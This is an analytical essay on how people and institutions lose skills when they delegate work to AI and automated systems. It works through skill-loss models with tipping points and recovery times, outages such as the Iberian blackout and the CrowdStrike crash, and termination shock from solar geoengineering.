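An organisation can lose a skill even if nobody in it forgets anything. Suppose a water plant has 25 staff who all once set chemical doses by hand, and a tenth of the staff leave each year. If their replacements only watch the software, about nine people will still know the manual method after ten years, about three after twenty and one after thirty. Testing the remaining veterans would not reveal the loss, because they still have the skill. Once the last one leaves, a refresher course cannot restore it, because none of the remaining staff ever learned it.

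This kind of loss takes decades and happens to institutions instead of individuals, and none of the experiments covers it. The case for it rests on reasoning like this and on historical examples of whole crafts disappearing. How serious the loss is depends on whether other organisations keep the skill. A plant that has lost its last manual operator can hire one from the next town if that town still doses by hand. But if every utility buys similar software in the same decade, they will all run out of teachers at about the same time.

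A good reply is that the machine could do the teaching. Pupils learned about as much from the guarded tutor as from a textbook, and students learned more with the assistant that Contractor and Reyes tested than without it. A utility that wanted its operators back could let them practise while the software checked their doses and corrected their mistakes. This supports the view that people could take back control gradually while the systems kept running. It would not help after a breakdown, because the software that did the teaching would be down too.

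No one knows how long such retraining would take. None of the researchers followed people whose skill had fallen to see how quickly they recovered it. Pedersen and colleagues came closest, but they found no clear decline to recover from. Hermann Ebbinghaus showed in the 1880s that people usually relearn forgotten material faster than they first learned it, so veterans may retrain faster than they first trained, though this wouldn't help people who never had the skill.

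Later writers sometimes make the evidence look more complete than it is. Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, write that students with the guarded tutor "recovered fully" and that others had lasting deficits. But the students with the guarded tutor had no measured decline to recover from, and Bastani and colleagues measured exam performance only within each session, so their data cannot show whether any deficit lasted. Park and colleagues also describe the Polish doctors as getting worse after twelve weeks of AI, "when the AI is removed", although the software was still in use on alternate days. And they treat a 38 per cent failure rate among pilots as a loss of about 38 per cent of their ability, assuming that nearly all of them could once do the tasks. They fitted a mathematical model of permanent skill loss to these numbers, and Huang and Vishnoi (2026), in *Path Dependence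 under Adaptive AI Delegation*, proposed a related one, but neither model can replace the missing measurements.

### Knowledge that machines find first

The skills discussed so far are ones that people had before machines took over. AI systems also discover things that no person has ever known, but some of this knowledge is easy for people to learn.

In October 2026, OpenAI published a faster method for multiplying matrices that AI had found, as Andreas Maier describes in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (2026). A matrix is a rectangular table of numbers, and computers multiply matrices constantly, for example to draw images or run AI models. Multiplying two n-by-n matrices with the method that students learn takes about n³ steps, so doubling n takes eight times as many steps. Over decades, mathematicians had lowered the exponent from 3 to about 2.37.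 The new method lowers it to 2.25, so doubling n for very large matrices takes only about 4.8 times as many steps. In November, OpenAI released a proof, also by AI, that the exponent can go no lower.

Outside researchers have since proved for themselves that the faster method works. They did not have to trust the AI or understand how it had reached the result, because a method of this kind is a list of steps that people can write down and check. A much older discovery shows how that goes. In 1969 the mathematician Volker Strassen found a way to multiply 2-by-2 matrices with seven multiplications where everyone had used eight. If the entries of the two matrices are a₁₁, a₁₂ and so on, and b₁₁, b₁₂ and so on, one entry of the answer has to be a₁₁b₁₂ + a₁₂b₂₂. Strassen gets it by adding two products:

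a₁₁(b₁₂ − b₂₂) + (a₁₁ + a₁₂)b₂₂ = a₁₁b₁₂ + a₁₂b₂₂.

Anyone who remembers school algebra can multiply out the brackets and see the two copies of a₁₁b₂₂ cancel. The saving comes from using some of the products in more than one entry. Finding seven products that give all four entries was hard, but checking them takes only a few minutes. People would understand the result just as well if a machine had found it.

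However, re-proving the new method required trained researchers. People can therefore learn from knowledge found by machines only while some of them have the training to understand it, and those people come from the same universities where students now ask chatbots for answers. A computer can check a proof when no specialist is available. The result on the exponent, for example, has a formal version in Lean, a program that verifies each step of a proof. This establishes that the result is true, but if no person had followed the argument, nobody could use its ideas to solve the next problem.

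The skill in the colonoscopy software is much harder for people to learn. It is held in parameters, the numbers inside a neural network that training adjusts. A hospital can copy these perfectly and keep them indefinitely, unlike a doctor's experience, but no doctor can find an adenoma by reading them. Until researchers can translate the parameters into something a person can apply, people can learn only from what the network does.

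People sometimes learn skills from the machines they use. In the Norwegian trial, Pedersen and colleagues expected that doctors who had watched software mark polyps for months would keep finding more of them without it. The inexperienced doctors did find more while the software was on, but after adjustment for differences between patients, no clear benefit remained once it was off. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, report better results for doctors who used such software from the start of their training, but they compared only six doctors. In chess, Lisa Schut and colleagues at Google DeepMind chose positions that illustrated ideas from the program AlphaZero and showed them to four grandmasters, who then got better at solving similar positions. These were among the best players in the world, so the result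 is weak evidence of what most people could learn.

Even a complete explanation of how a machine does its work would not always let people do that work themselves. A physicist who understood all the calculations made by the network at DIII-D still could not do them by hand fast enough to shape the plasma.

Water treatment is slow enough for people to do. One operator at Hwaseong could teach another the old method, with its laboratory test and reference table. A utility that had forgotten the method could draw up a new table from records of the water's condition and the dose the software set on several thousand past days, though it would learn little from the software's parameters. The new table would be cruder than the software and would fail in conditions the records did not cover, but people could use it with the software off.

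## How can a gradual change contain a point of no return?

Researchers measured partial losses of skill in Polish hospitals and Turkish classrooms, and nothing in those studies points to a sudden break. But for the handover to be irreversible, there must be a point beyond which people cannot simply go back. A process can move in small, even steps and still contain such a point if two of its parts reinforce each other.

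Suppose a village bus needs 30 regular passengers to cover its costs. When it has fewer, the company cuts a few journeys, and the thinner timetable drives more passengers away. When it has more, the company adds journeys, which attract more passengers. A route with 31 passengers will therefore grow into a full service, while a route with 29 will dwindle to nothing. Mathematicians call a system with two stable outcomes bistable. The basin boundary, here 30 passengers, separates the starting states that lead to one outcome from those that lead to the other. When a passenger buys a car and the route drops from 30 to 29, the change is no larger than the earlier drop from 36 to 35, but it starts the route's decline.

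Now suppose the route is down to ten passengers and the company restores the last few journeys it cut. Most of the former passengers own cars by now, so the bus still loses money and the decline resumes. To save the route, the company would have to restore most of the timetable and run it at a loss until 30 people had come back. Engineers and physicists call this hysteresis, meaning that the way back differs from the way out. The company can still save the route, but doing so costs more the longer it waits.

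### Skill and delegation

The model by Huang and Vishnoi has the same structure, with a person's skill in place of the passengers and the use of AI in place of the timetable. The person does many similar tasks and passes a fraction p of them to an AI system. The person's skill is θ, which runs from 0 to 1, and the AI's skill is a fixed number θₐ on the same scale. Work done at skill θ has a loss, or shortfall from perfection, of (1 − θ)². Two equations describe how skill and delegation change over time:

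dθ/dt = θ(1 − θ) × [(1 − p)(1 − θ) − Δpθ]

dp/dt = κp(1 − p) × [(1 − θ)² − (1 − θₐ)²]

In the skill equation, (1 − p)(1 − θ) represents learning. People learn from the tasks they keep, and they learn faster when they have more left to learn. The term Δpθ represents forgetting, which grows with the share of tasks delegated, and Δ sets its strength. In the delegation equation, the expression in square brackets compares the person's loss with the AI's. People delegate more when the AI does better work than they do and less when it does worse, and κ sets how quickly they adjust. The factors θ(1 − θ) and p(1 − p) keep θ and p between 0 and 1.

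Delegation reduces practice, which lowers skill, which makes the AI look better by comparison, which encourages more delegation. Without this loop there would be no boundary to cross. If the person held p constant, skill would settle at

(1 − p) / (1 − p + Δp)

from any starting level above zero. With Δ = 2, someone who always delegated exactly 30 per cent of tasks would end up with a skill of 0.54.

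Once p is free to respond, there are two stable end states. In one, the person has full skill and delegates nothing (θ = 1, p = 0). In the other, the person has no skill and delegates everything (θ = 0, p = 1). Between them lies a saddle, a state of balance that the slightest push upsets, at

θ = θₐ, p = (1 − θₐ) / (1 − θₐ + Δθₐ).

The name comes from the shape of a mountain pass. A ball rolling exactly along the ridge would come to rest at the pass, but a ball slightly to either side would roll down into one of the valleys. Huang and Vishnoi prove that the ridge is a single curve from no skill and no delegation to full skill and full delegation, along which delegation never falls as skill rises. Anyone who starts with more delegation than the curve allows at their level of skill eventually loses the skill. They also prove that skill and delegation cannot cycle forever.

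### Two learners

By default, Huang and Vishnoi set the AI's skill to 0.5, κ to 3 and Δ to 2, which puts the saddle at θ = 0.5 and p = 0.5/1.5 = 1/3. A person in that state is exactly as good as the AI, so they have no reason to change p. Their skill also stays constant, because learning (2/3 × 1/2 = 1/3) equals forgetting (2 × 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/3).

Take two learners, Ana and Ben, who both start with a skill of 0.4, a little below the AI's. Ana delegates 10 per cent of her tasks and Ben delegates 30 per cent. Their initial rates of change are

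Ana: dθ/dt = 0.24 × (0.9 × 0.6 − 2 × 0.1 × 0.4) = 0.110, dp/dt = 3 × 0.1 × 0.9 × (0.36 − 0.25) = 0.030

Ben: dθ/dt = 0.24 × (0.7 × 0.6 − 2 × 0.3 × 0.4) = 0.043, dp/dt = 3 × 0.3 × 0.7 × (0.36 − 0.25) = 0.069

Both are getting better and delegating more. Numerical integration, which repeatedly recalculates these rates as the state changes, shows where they go from there.

| Time | Ana's skill | Ana delegates | Ben's skill | Ben delegates |
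|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 10% | 0.40 | 30% |
| 1 | 0.50 | 12% | 0.43 | 36% |
| 2 | 0.57 | 11% | 0.43 | 41% |
| 3 | 0.63 | 8% | 0.42 | 47% |
| 5 | 0.73 | 4% | 0.35 | 65% |
| 10 | 0.86 | under 1% | 0.11 | over 99% |

Ana becomes more skilled than the AI soon after time 1, and from then on she has less and less reason to use it. Ben's skill peaks at about 0.43, below the AI's. By then he is delegating so much that he forgets faster than he learns, and each further loss of skill gives him more reason to use the AI. At a skill of 0.4, the boundary between these two outcomes is about 24 per cent delegation, so a learner who delegated 23 per cent would end up like Ana and one who delegated 25 per cent would end up like Ben.

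The boundary is much lower for beginners. It is about 7 per cent at a skill of 0.2 and about 62 per cent at 0.8. In this model, experts can therefore delegate a good deal without risk, but a beginner who delegates one task in ten will never become competent.

Ben's example also shows why undoing the last step may not be enough. At the start, he could have saved his skill by cutting delegation from 30 to 23 per cent. At time 5 the same cut would fail, because his skill has fallen to 0.35 and the boundary at that level is about 19 per cent. By time 10 he would have to cut delegation to below about 2 per cent.

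Ben could still recover fairly easily if he stopped using the AI altogether. With p at zero, the skill equation reduces to dθ/dt = θ(1 − θ)², which is positive at any skill between 0 and 1. Starting from 0.11, he would be back at 0.4 in a little over two units of time, although he took ten to fall that far. After about three units he would match the AI. The poor quality of his work in the meantime keeps him in the low state. His own loss would at first be about 0.79, against 0.25 for the AI, and somebody would have to put up with that until he had relearned the job. A student may be able to work that badly for a while, but an air traffic controller could not practise that way on real aircraft.

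The early benefit that draws people in is real but temporary. At the start, Ben's mix of his own work and the AI's has an average loss of 0.33, compared with 0.36 if he worked alone. But without the AI, he would have matched its skill by time 0.74, and his loss at time 1 would have been 0.22 instead of 0.30. Huang and Vishnoi prove that all learners who start below the AI's level do worse from some point on than they would have without it. Learners like Ana eventually catch up almost completely, but Ben's loss stays at about 0.25 because the AI now does all his work and never improves.

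### Why better AI claims more people

Huang and Vishnoi also prove that raising the AI's skill can never move the boundary up. The argument is easier to follow in terms of the person's skill gap, 1 − θ. A larger gap speeds up delegation, and more delegation widens the gap. A better AI also speeds up delegation and does nothing to narrow the gap. So if two people start in the same state, the one with the better AI will at every later moment delegate at least as much and have at least as large a gap. Anyone who would lose the skill with a given AI would therefore also lose it with a better one.

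The boundary falls towards zero as the AI approaches perfection, so for any learner who delegates at all and has not yet mastered the skill, some level of AI is good enough to put them in the losing region. Ana is safe with an AI of skill 0.5. With one of skill 0.8 and nothing else changed, her own skill climbs to about 0.51 by time 2 and then falls for good.

This result is a precise version of Kaczynski's idea that people drift into dependence because machines work well. But in the same equations, the outcome is less harmful when the AI is more skilled. Someone who has lost all skill produces work with a loss of 0.25 when relying on an AI of skill 0.5, but only 0.04 with an AI of skill 0.8. As long as the AI keeps working and doing what its users want, they may be better off than they ever were on their own.

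### How far to trust it

Huang and Vishnoi present their model as a description of qualitative behaviour, not a forecast. They did not fit it to measurements of people, so the units of time in the table are not weeks or years. They explain how a researcher could estimate all the quantities from records of who did which task and how well, but they illustrate the method only on synthetic data.

They tested, mostly by simulation, whether the two basins persist under other assumptions. The basins persist when people judge the AI's performance with random error, when they have several skills, or when the AI is good at some tasks and bad at others. If people overestimate the AI, the losing region grows. If people learn something from watching the AI work, the low state moves up from zero but still involves full delegation. These results make it less likely that the basins are an accident of the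 particular formulas.

The variations still assume that people decide how much to delegate only by comparing results, without looking ahead or being told to practise. Under this assumption, any difference between the person and the AI keeps pushing p in the same direction, so the only stable outcomes are to delegate everything or nothing. In practice, many people settle somewhere in between. Experienced programmers may let an AI write routine code for years while doing the difficult parts themselves, and a school can forbid calculators in half of its lessons. A rule that holds p constant removes the boundary, as the earlier formula shows. The model is best read as describing what happens when nobody makes such a rule.

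### A threshold near 0.85

Park and colleagues make a bolder claim, that there is a particular level of AI capability at which human skill collapses. Their equations resemble those of Huang and Vishnoi. Human capability is H, the share of tasks delegated is D, and the capability of the AI relative to a human expert is K:

dH/dt = α(H + ε)(1 − H)(1 − D) − βHD

dD/dt = γ(K − H)(1 − D)D + δD(1 − D)D̄

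In the first line, people again learn at rate α and forget at rate β. The small number ε, set at 0.01, lets people with no skill begin to learn, for instance from teachers or books. In the second line, people delegate more when the AI is better than they are. Social pressure also leads them to copy the average delegation around them, D̄, with strength δ. A population at H = 1 and D = 0 stays there after small disturbances as long as K is below 1, while a population at H = 0 and D = 1 stays there whatever K is.

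Park and colleagues then simulated 100 people for 200 steps with random noise, repeating this 50 times for each of 50 values of K. With K below 0.80, average capability stayed above 0.80. It ended at 0.59 with K at 0.85, at 0.16 with K at 0.90 and at 0.05 with K at 0.95. They put the threshold where capability falls most steeply as K rises, at about 0.85, and report that it stays between roughly 0.82 and 0.92 when they vary the rates. They call the effect the "enrichment paradox", after a finding in ecology that a richer food supply can destabilize populations of predators and prey.

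The figure of 0.85 does not follow from the equations alone. In the equations, the skilled state remains stable until K reaches 1. Park and colleagues acknowledge this and explain that noise pushes people across the boundary earlier. But the result also depends on where the simulated people begin, which is at a capability of about 0.8 and a delegation of 0.1. With γ and δ both at 0.5, the direction in which delegation first moves depends on the sign of

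0.5 × (K − 0.8) + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5 × (K − 0.7).

Delegation therefore starts to rise as soon as K exceeds 0.7. If the simulated people began at 0.95 and 0.02 instead, it would not start to rise until K exceeded 0.93, and the paper's supplement says such a population keeps nearly all its capability for every K below 1. The equations tip somewhere between 0.7 and 0.8 when solved without noise from the usual starting point. The simulations also include occasional AI failures and a setting called "scope", the share of tasks that AI can do. Scope appears in neither equation, which is odd because Park and colleagues use it to explain why pocket calculators did no comparable harm. A reader could look for it in their published code, but 0.85 is clearly a property of one set of simulations and not a constant of human learning.

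### Is the dependent state really a trap?

Park and colleagues call the state of full dependence "near-absorbing", meaning that a society can leave it only extremely slowly. They estimate that capability would take about 2,000 time units to rise from zero to one half after the AI disappears, and conclude that a society that delegated for a decade would need centuries to recover.

Their own equation gives a much shorter time. With D at zero, it becomes dH/dt = α(H + ε)(1 − H), and the time needed to get from 0 to H is

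ln[(H + ε) / (ε(1 − H))] / (α(1 + ε)).

With α = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, reaching one half takes about 92 units. The estimate of 2,000 is 1/(αε), which is based on the very slow learning rate at zero skill, but people in the model learn faster as they become more skilled. Park and colleagues also report a recovery time of 77.8 units, which matches what the equation gives for a climb from 0.01 to one half. Falling from one half to 0.01 under full delegation takes about 130 units at their usual forgetting rate of 0.03, so recovery in this model is somewhat quicker than loss.

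In both models, a lost skill can return once people stop using the machine, unless ε is zero and nobody has any skill left. But people will not drift back by themselves while they keep using it.

### What the data can tell us

Park and colleagues set the forgetting rate, β, by taking one reported decline from each of four fields and choosing the value that reproduced it. For the Turkish pupils, a 17 per cent decline over four sessions gives β = −ln(0.83)/4 = 0.047 per session. One adjustable number can always match one measurement, so the match is not evidence for the equations, as Park and colleagues concede. Some of the declines are also doubtful measures of lost skill, for the reasons given earlier about the pupils, the Polish doctors and the pilots.

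Their main test uses mathematics scores from PISA, an international assessment of 15-year-olds, in 15 countries from 2003 to 2022. They had no record of how much mathematics pupils delegated, so they used the share of people with internet access instead. With three adjustable numbers, the model accounts for 94.6 per cent of the variation in 102 scores. Separate straight lines for each country fit slightly better but need 30 numbers, and the model scores better after a standard statistical penalty for complexity.

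That is a decent fit, but it tests only the equation for H. Park and colleagues took the internet figures from outside the model and never used the equation for D. Without the feedback between H and D there is no basin boundary, so even if the scores followed the curve perfectly, they would not show whether there is a threshold. Many other things also changed in those years, including curricula, the make-up of the school population and, towards the end, school closures during the pandemic.

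Scores have kept falling since. The average mathematics score across the OECD, the group of mostly wealthy countries that runs PISA, was 463 points in 2025, nine lower than in 2022, according to the OECD's *Student performance in PISA 2025*. Between 2015 and 2025 it fell by 22 points, while the average for the other participants fell by eight (OECD, 2026). This fits the idea that countries with more technology lose more, but there are exceptions such as the United States, where mathematics scores hardly changed between 2022 and 2025, according to Chalkbeat's *PISA results 2025 show US gaining as other countries decline* (2026).

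PISA now includes questions about AI, so researchers no longer need to use internet access as a stand-in. The OECD's *PISA 2025 Results (Volume I)* reports that 46 per cent of pupils in OECD countries use chatbots at least weekly to help them learn. Pupils who say they do not use AI to draft their written assignments score higher than those who do, though struggling pupils may also be more likely to ask for a draft. A better test would follow the same pupils for several years and check whether those who start with similar skill but different habits end up with different levels of skill, as Ana and Ben do.

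Park and colleagues also estimated K for real AI systems, dividing each system's score by that of human experts on tests of general knowledge, programming, medicine and law. GPT-4 scored 0.86 in March 2023, just above the threshold, and GPT-4.1 scored 0.96 in April 2025. (With a lower estimate of its bar exam result, GPT-4 drops to 0.83.) If the threshold were real and these scores measured K properly, people in these professions would have been sliding towards dependence for more than three years. The trials described earlier found some harm, some benefit and a good deal of uncertainty, but nothing like a collapse. However, the model has no real-world timescale, so nobody can tell how much decline to expect by now. Test scores also overstate what a system can do in a real job, and Park and colleagues treat their values as upper limits. They call the threshold "a model-derived hypothesis",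 which is fair, although the paper's abstract presents it with much more confidence.

### From one learner to a society

A society of learners does not have to behave like a single learner such as Ben. Suppose a thousand people all start with a skill of 0.4, and their delegation is spread evenly between zero and 50 per cent. With an AI of skill 0.5, the roughly 520 people who delegate more than 24 per cent lose the skill and the other 480 become experts, so the society as a whole does not tip either way. As the AI improves, the number who lose the skill rises steadily. With an AI of skill 0.8 it would exceed 900, but some experts would remain.

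Neither model accounts for the fact that those experts can teach. In both, people learn by practising alone, and someone with hardly any skill learns slowly because there is little to build on. A good teacher removes much of that difficulty. If ten remaining experts each trained four people over two years, and everyone trained did the same in turn, there would be 50 experts after two years and more than 31,000 after ten. This calculation is optimistic because it assumes that pupils are available and that somebody pays for their time. But it suggests that a society's ability to recover may depend less on its average skill than on whether it still has a few people who can teach, and on how long it can wait for their pupils to learn.

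In the simulations of Park and colleagues, people influence one another only by copying how much others delegate. At each step, newcomers replace two per cent of the population and arrive with its average skill, so each generation starts with less skill than the last. When newcomers instead started with a skill of 0.5, as they might if schools kept up their standards, skill declined more slowly but ended at much the same level, because the newcomers then met the same AI and social pressure as everyone else. Schooling alone may not be enough if people lose their skills once they start work.

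Because of that social pressure, a society might do worse than its members would separately. A worker with a capability of 0.9, acting alone, would delegate less and less to an AI with a capability of 0.85, since the AI's work is worse. But if γ and δ are equal, the pressure to copy colleagues outweighs this tendency once they delegate more than 5 per cent of their tasks on average. Park and colleagues chose that strength of pressure without measuring it, and it seems high. Still, the mechanism is plausible, and the competition between firms described earlier could have the same effect.

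Delegation also frees time that people can spend getting good at something else. Park and colleagues examined this with two skills instead of one. When AI could do only one skill and people spent all the time they saved on the other, their total capability ended slightly higher than before, but when AI could do both, both skills collapsed. Whether a society gains or loses from a handover would then depend on whether there is always some worthwhile skill that AI does not yet have. Kulveit and colleagues' argument about jobs depends on the same question.

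Even if a society had a basin boundary of this kind, it could cross it without passing the point of no return. Beyond the boundary, a system no longer recovers by itself, but a government, an employer or a determined learner can push it back across, as the bus company could by running empty buses for a year. Whether a whole society could do this depends on what people would have to go without while they relearned the work, which neither model includes.

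## What would taking control back destroy?

To relearn a job, people may first have to stop the machine that does it. Stopping it may ruin only the machine, or it may hurt the people who rely on the service. If the machine was holding a natural process in check, stopping it can also harm people who never used the service.

If the controller at the DIII-D tokamak failed during a discharge, the plasma would be gone in a fraction of a second. At worst, this would damage the inside of the machine and delay the researchers' work by some months. An insulin pump is far cheaper, but a wearer who loses one and has no other insulin is soon in danger. About a quarter of the Netherlands lies below sea level, and pumps keep it dry. If all the pumps stopped for good, rain and seepage would gradually flood this land, and the water might ruin the pumps too.

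### Can the damage stay with the machines?

The claim that the handover can't be reversed sounds less alarming if people would have to sacrifice only the machines to take control back. That is possible when nobody urgently needs what a machine produces, nothing else depends on it, and the process it runs stops safely without it. A broker who switches off a share-trading program loses some income, but the exchange keeps running. An AI company that halts the agents in its own laboratory loses research time. But switching off the exchange's own software would stop every broker from trading there, because all their orders pass through it.

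A machine can stop meeting these conditions without changing, because other systems come to depend on it. Satellite navigation was once a convenience for drivers who still carried maps. Power grids, mobile networks and banks now take the exact time from the same satellites, so shutting them down would disrupt services that people don't associate with satellites.

Wrecking a machine is also a poor way to regain control of what it does. The owners of a program can usually restore it from a copy in another building, so burning one computer may achieve little. Pumps and valves are harder to replace, and people would need them to run the plant by hand. The Erewhonians burned the workshops and the books along with the machines because they wanted to make recovery as slow as possible.

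Philosophers disagree about whether anyone could wrong an AI system by destroying it. If so, even a catastrophe confined to machines might have victims.

### Two days of water

Suppose an automated system stops without warning. Let B be the time for which buffers keep the service going, and R the time people need to restore it by other means. They can regain control without catastrophe only if

B > R.

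This test is simplified, and the figures in the example are invented. A water utility stores enough treated water for two days of normal use. Today, its operators could get the plant running by hand within 12 hours of losing the software, with 36 hours of water left in the tanks. Ten years later, those operators have retired, and the utility has replaced its hand valves with motorised ones that only the software can move. If the software failed then, the utility would need five days to find people who know the work, fit new valves and test the water. The tanks would be empty after two days, so the town would have no treated water for three.

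Residents can make the water last longer. If they cut their use to a fraction u of normal, and tankers bring in a fraction t of normal demand, the water lasts 2/(u − t) days. Halving consumption alone gives four days, which is still too short. If tankers also supplied a tenth of normal demand, the water would last 2/(0.5 − 0.1) = 5 days, which only just covers the repair. But if the neighbouring towns use the same software and it fails everywhere at once, they will need their tankers themselves.

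The time it takes to notice a failure also matters. If staff need ten hours to discover that the software is setting the wrong dose, the tanks may already be full of bad water, leaving no buffer. Manual operation also has to produce enough water. If today's operators could meet only 80 per cent of demand by hand, the remaining day and a half of stored water would cover the shortfall for about a week, and after that residents would have to use less.

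A utility that fails the test would harm people, but not always catastrophically. Most households can manage for three days on bottled or boiled water, but a hospital may have to move its dialysis patients on the first day.

The test applies only when the system stops before people are ready. If the utility could choose the date, it could train operators and install valves while the software was still running, and the tanks would have to cover only the few hours of the changeover. But the system's owner might refuse to let people prepare, or the system might break down before they started.

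### What happened when systems stopped

Just after half past twelve on 28 April 2025, more than 50 million people lost electricity across nearly all of mainland Spain and Portugal. The voltage on the Spanish grid had risen too high. Generators disconnected automatically to protect their equipment, which pushed the voltage up further and made more of them disconnect. The grid collapsed within seconds. Trains stopped between stations, and phone networks failed as their batteries ran down.

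Most power stations need outside electricity to start, so engineers cannot simply switch a dead grid back on. In Spain, they began with power from France and Morocco and from hydroelectric stations that can start on their own. They restored power to small sections of the grid, matched their frequencies and joined them together. Portugal relied on one hydroelectric station and one gas-fired station that could start without the grid. The Portuguese grid was working again shortly after midnight and the Spanish one by about four in the morning.

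The automatic protection had cut off the power to prevent damage to the machines, so the engineers could restart them. If the blackout had destroyed large transformers, replacing them could have taken a year or more.

Hospitals ran on diesel generators during the blackout. A home ventilator's battery may last only a few hours. Officials or news reports linked at least seven deaths in Spain to the blackout, including that of a woman who depended on a home ventilator. Three members of one family apparently died from a generator's fumes. The average buffer is therefore a poor measure of safety, because the people with the shortest buffers are harmed first.

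Repairing the damage from a software failure in July 2024 took much longer than correcting the mistake that caused it. CrowdStrike, which sells security software, sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. It withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but many of the crashed computers could not start and so could not download the correction. Technicians had to restart them one at a time and delete the bad file by hand, often after finding a recovery key for an encrypted disk. If every computer had needed 15 minutes, the job would have taken 53,000 technicians a working week.

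Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, some airport staff wrote boarding passes by hand, and hospitals postponed operations. Ten days later, CrowdStrike reported that about 99 per cent of its customers' Windows machines were online again. The crash had affected fewer than one Windows computer in a hundred, so technicians could look up instructions and recovery keys on machines that still worked.

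*Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026), an Associated Press report, describes several large American systems that failed within a week of one another in November 2026. On 11 November, Microsoft's email and office tools failed around the world, partly because of a hidden defect in a network fix that the company had begun installing in the summer. Two days later, a fault in the Federal Aviation Administration's network grounded flights across the United States for more than four hours, the longest such stop in 25 years. A software bug delayed payments at JPMorgan Chase on 16 November. The next day, an update interrupted Apple's App Store, and the National Security Agency (NSA) lost an internal network for classified messages during routine maintenance. The government and the companies say they have no evidence that the outages were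 connected or that a cyberattack caused them.

Stopping air traffic is fairly safe because aircraft that have not taken off can wait. Passengers still faced cancellations and delays while the airlines recovered. Bank customers can also usually wait a few hours for a payment, but a business that must pay its staff that day may have less time.

The NSA's outage shows that a planned interruption can also go wrong. AI had helped to find serious flaws in PHP, a programming language that runs many websites, and organisations hurried to repair them. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said the repairs had caused some systems, including those at the NSA, to "not come back up" as expected. A system switched off temporarily to regain control might also fail to restart.

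In all these cases, people repaired the automated systems and then went back to relying on them. We can therefore learn from the outages how long repairs take, but not how long people would need to learn to manage without the systems. Spain also had neighbours with electricity, and CrowdStrike's customers had other computers. In a failure that affected everyone at once, no such help would be available.

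### Ten million survivors

Haff estimated that without technology, the human population would shrink to about ten million, roughly its size in the Stone Age.

Even this estimate of ten million is closer to the number of people Stone Age technology could support than to the number who could live without any technology. According to The Technium, a website by the writer Kevin Kelly, every human tribe has had at least a few simple tools, such as bone knives or sharpened sticks. Stone Age people also knew how to make their tools and find their food, which few of us do, so the population might fall below ten million before it recovered.

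The estimate is a plausible account of what would happen if people lost everything, but it is of very little use in judging what would happen if they withdrew one system. The same goes for Kaczynski's warning about switching off the machines. If K-water removed its dosing software, it would still have its pipes, pumps, chemicals and laboratories, and residents of Hwaseong had treated water before the software was installed. A planned return to manual dosing might cost the company about as much as the software now saves, plus the cost of training staff and of any mistakes they made.

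We also can't calculate the harm from losing one system by dividing up the harm from losing them all. Suppose half of humanity would die without electricity, half without artificial fertiliser and half without clean water. Those deaths add up to one and a half times the world's population, because many people need all three and are counted three times.

Some single withdrawals would still be catastrophic. By common estimates, nearly half of the world's people depend on food grown with synthetic nitrogen fertiliser, and farmers could not replace it within a season. But factories made this fertiliser for decades before computers controlled them, so people could take over the computers' decisions and keep the fertiliser. This is impossible where people are too slow to make the decisions, as in controlling a plasma, and dangerous where the process continues while they decide.

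### If the cooling stopped

Solar geoengineering would create a danger of this kind on the largest scale. In the best-studied method, aircraft would spread reflective particles in the stratosphere, the layer of air above most of our weather, to send a little sunlight back into space. Nobody has done this on a scale large enough to noticeably cool the planet. The particles would mask the warming from greenhouse gases without removing the gases. They would fall out of the stratosphere within a year or two, so aircraft would have to keep replacing them, possibly for decades or centuries. *A Fate Worse Than Warming?* (2021), a study of worst-case outcomes, suggests that a machine-learning system might manage the scheme because the scheme would need constant adjustment.

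If the flights stopped, the hidden warming would appear quickly, an effect known as termination shock. *The impact of abrupt suspension of solar radiation management* (Jones, Haywood and colleagues, 2013) compared this effect in 11 climate models. In each model, carbon dioxide rose by 1 per cent a year while the researchers dimmed the sun to cancel the warming. After 50 years, the simulated world was on average 0.12°C warmer than before industrialisation, compared with 1.33°C in matching simulations without dimming. The researchers then restored full sunlight all at once.

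Over the next decade, the world warmed on average 4.1 times as fast as in the simulations without dimming, with individual models ranging from 2.4 to 7 times. Those simulations warmed by a little under 0.3°C a decade, so the average works out at roughly 1.2°C in ten years. The difference between the masked and unmasked temperatures shrank approximately as

gap after t years = 1.2°C × e^(−t/6.3).

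It would be about 1°C after one year, 0.5°C after five and 0.25°C after ten. Land and high latitudes warmed fastest, and Arctic sea ice shrank rapidly. The models disagreed about the effect on plant growth. SRM360's *What Is Termination Shock?* cites a separate study in which species had to move almost three times as fast as under moderate warming to stay in suitable habitat.

Jones and colleagues designed their experiment to compare models, not to predict the future. The experiment also makes the stop more abrupt than it would be in reality, because a simulated sun can return to full strength instantly but real particles would take time to fall. The Royal Society's *Solar radiation modification* (2025) estimates that the climate would return close to its unmasked state in one to two decades, which would still be very fast for forests and farmers.

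*The Risk of Termination Shock From Solar Geoengineering* (Parker and Irvine, 2018) argues that people could avoid termination shock more easily than most writers had assumed. A shock would occur only if a large amount of cooling stopped suddenly and stayed off for many months. About half of the eventual warming appears within a decade, so losing 0.4°C of cooling would add about 0.2°C in that time. Parker and Irvine consider this roughly the most warming a sudden stop could cause without being a shock. People could end a larger scheme at the same rate by phasing it out over about 50 years for each degree of cooling.

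Even a sudden stop would leave some time to act. About 92 per cent of the particles would remain after one month and half would remain after eight, and the oceans would delay the warming further. SRM360 reports a simulation in which a large scheme lost about 20 per cent of its cooling after a one-year interruption and recovered once it restarted. In the buffer test, B is therefore at least several months. R could be weeks if another country had aircraft ready, or years if someone first had to build a fleet of hundreds of aircraft.

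Parker and Irvine therefore recommend keeping spare aircraft and spreading the scheme over many airfields and several countries. They also think that even a badly damaged economy could afford to restart it, at an assumed cost of $50 billion in the first year. That would exceed 1 per cent of the combined output of the world's 20 largest economies only if that output fell by more than 90 per cent. By comparison, the Second World War reduced Europe's output by 21 per cent.

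McKinnon, in *The Panglossian politics of the geoclique*, replies that these precautions would require states and private companies to trust one another for decades. Spreading the work over several countries could make the scheme more fragile. If the drones came from China, the nozzles from Russia and the sulphur compounds from Iran, a disaster in any of those countries could stop the whole scheme. A country with a complete fleet of its own would have immense power, so rivals might race to build fleets and sabotage each other's to gain control of the world's temperature.

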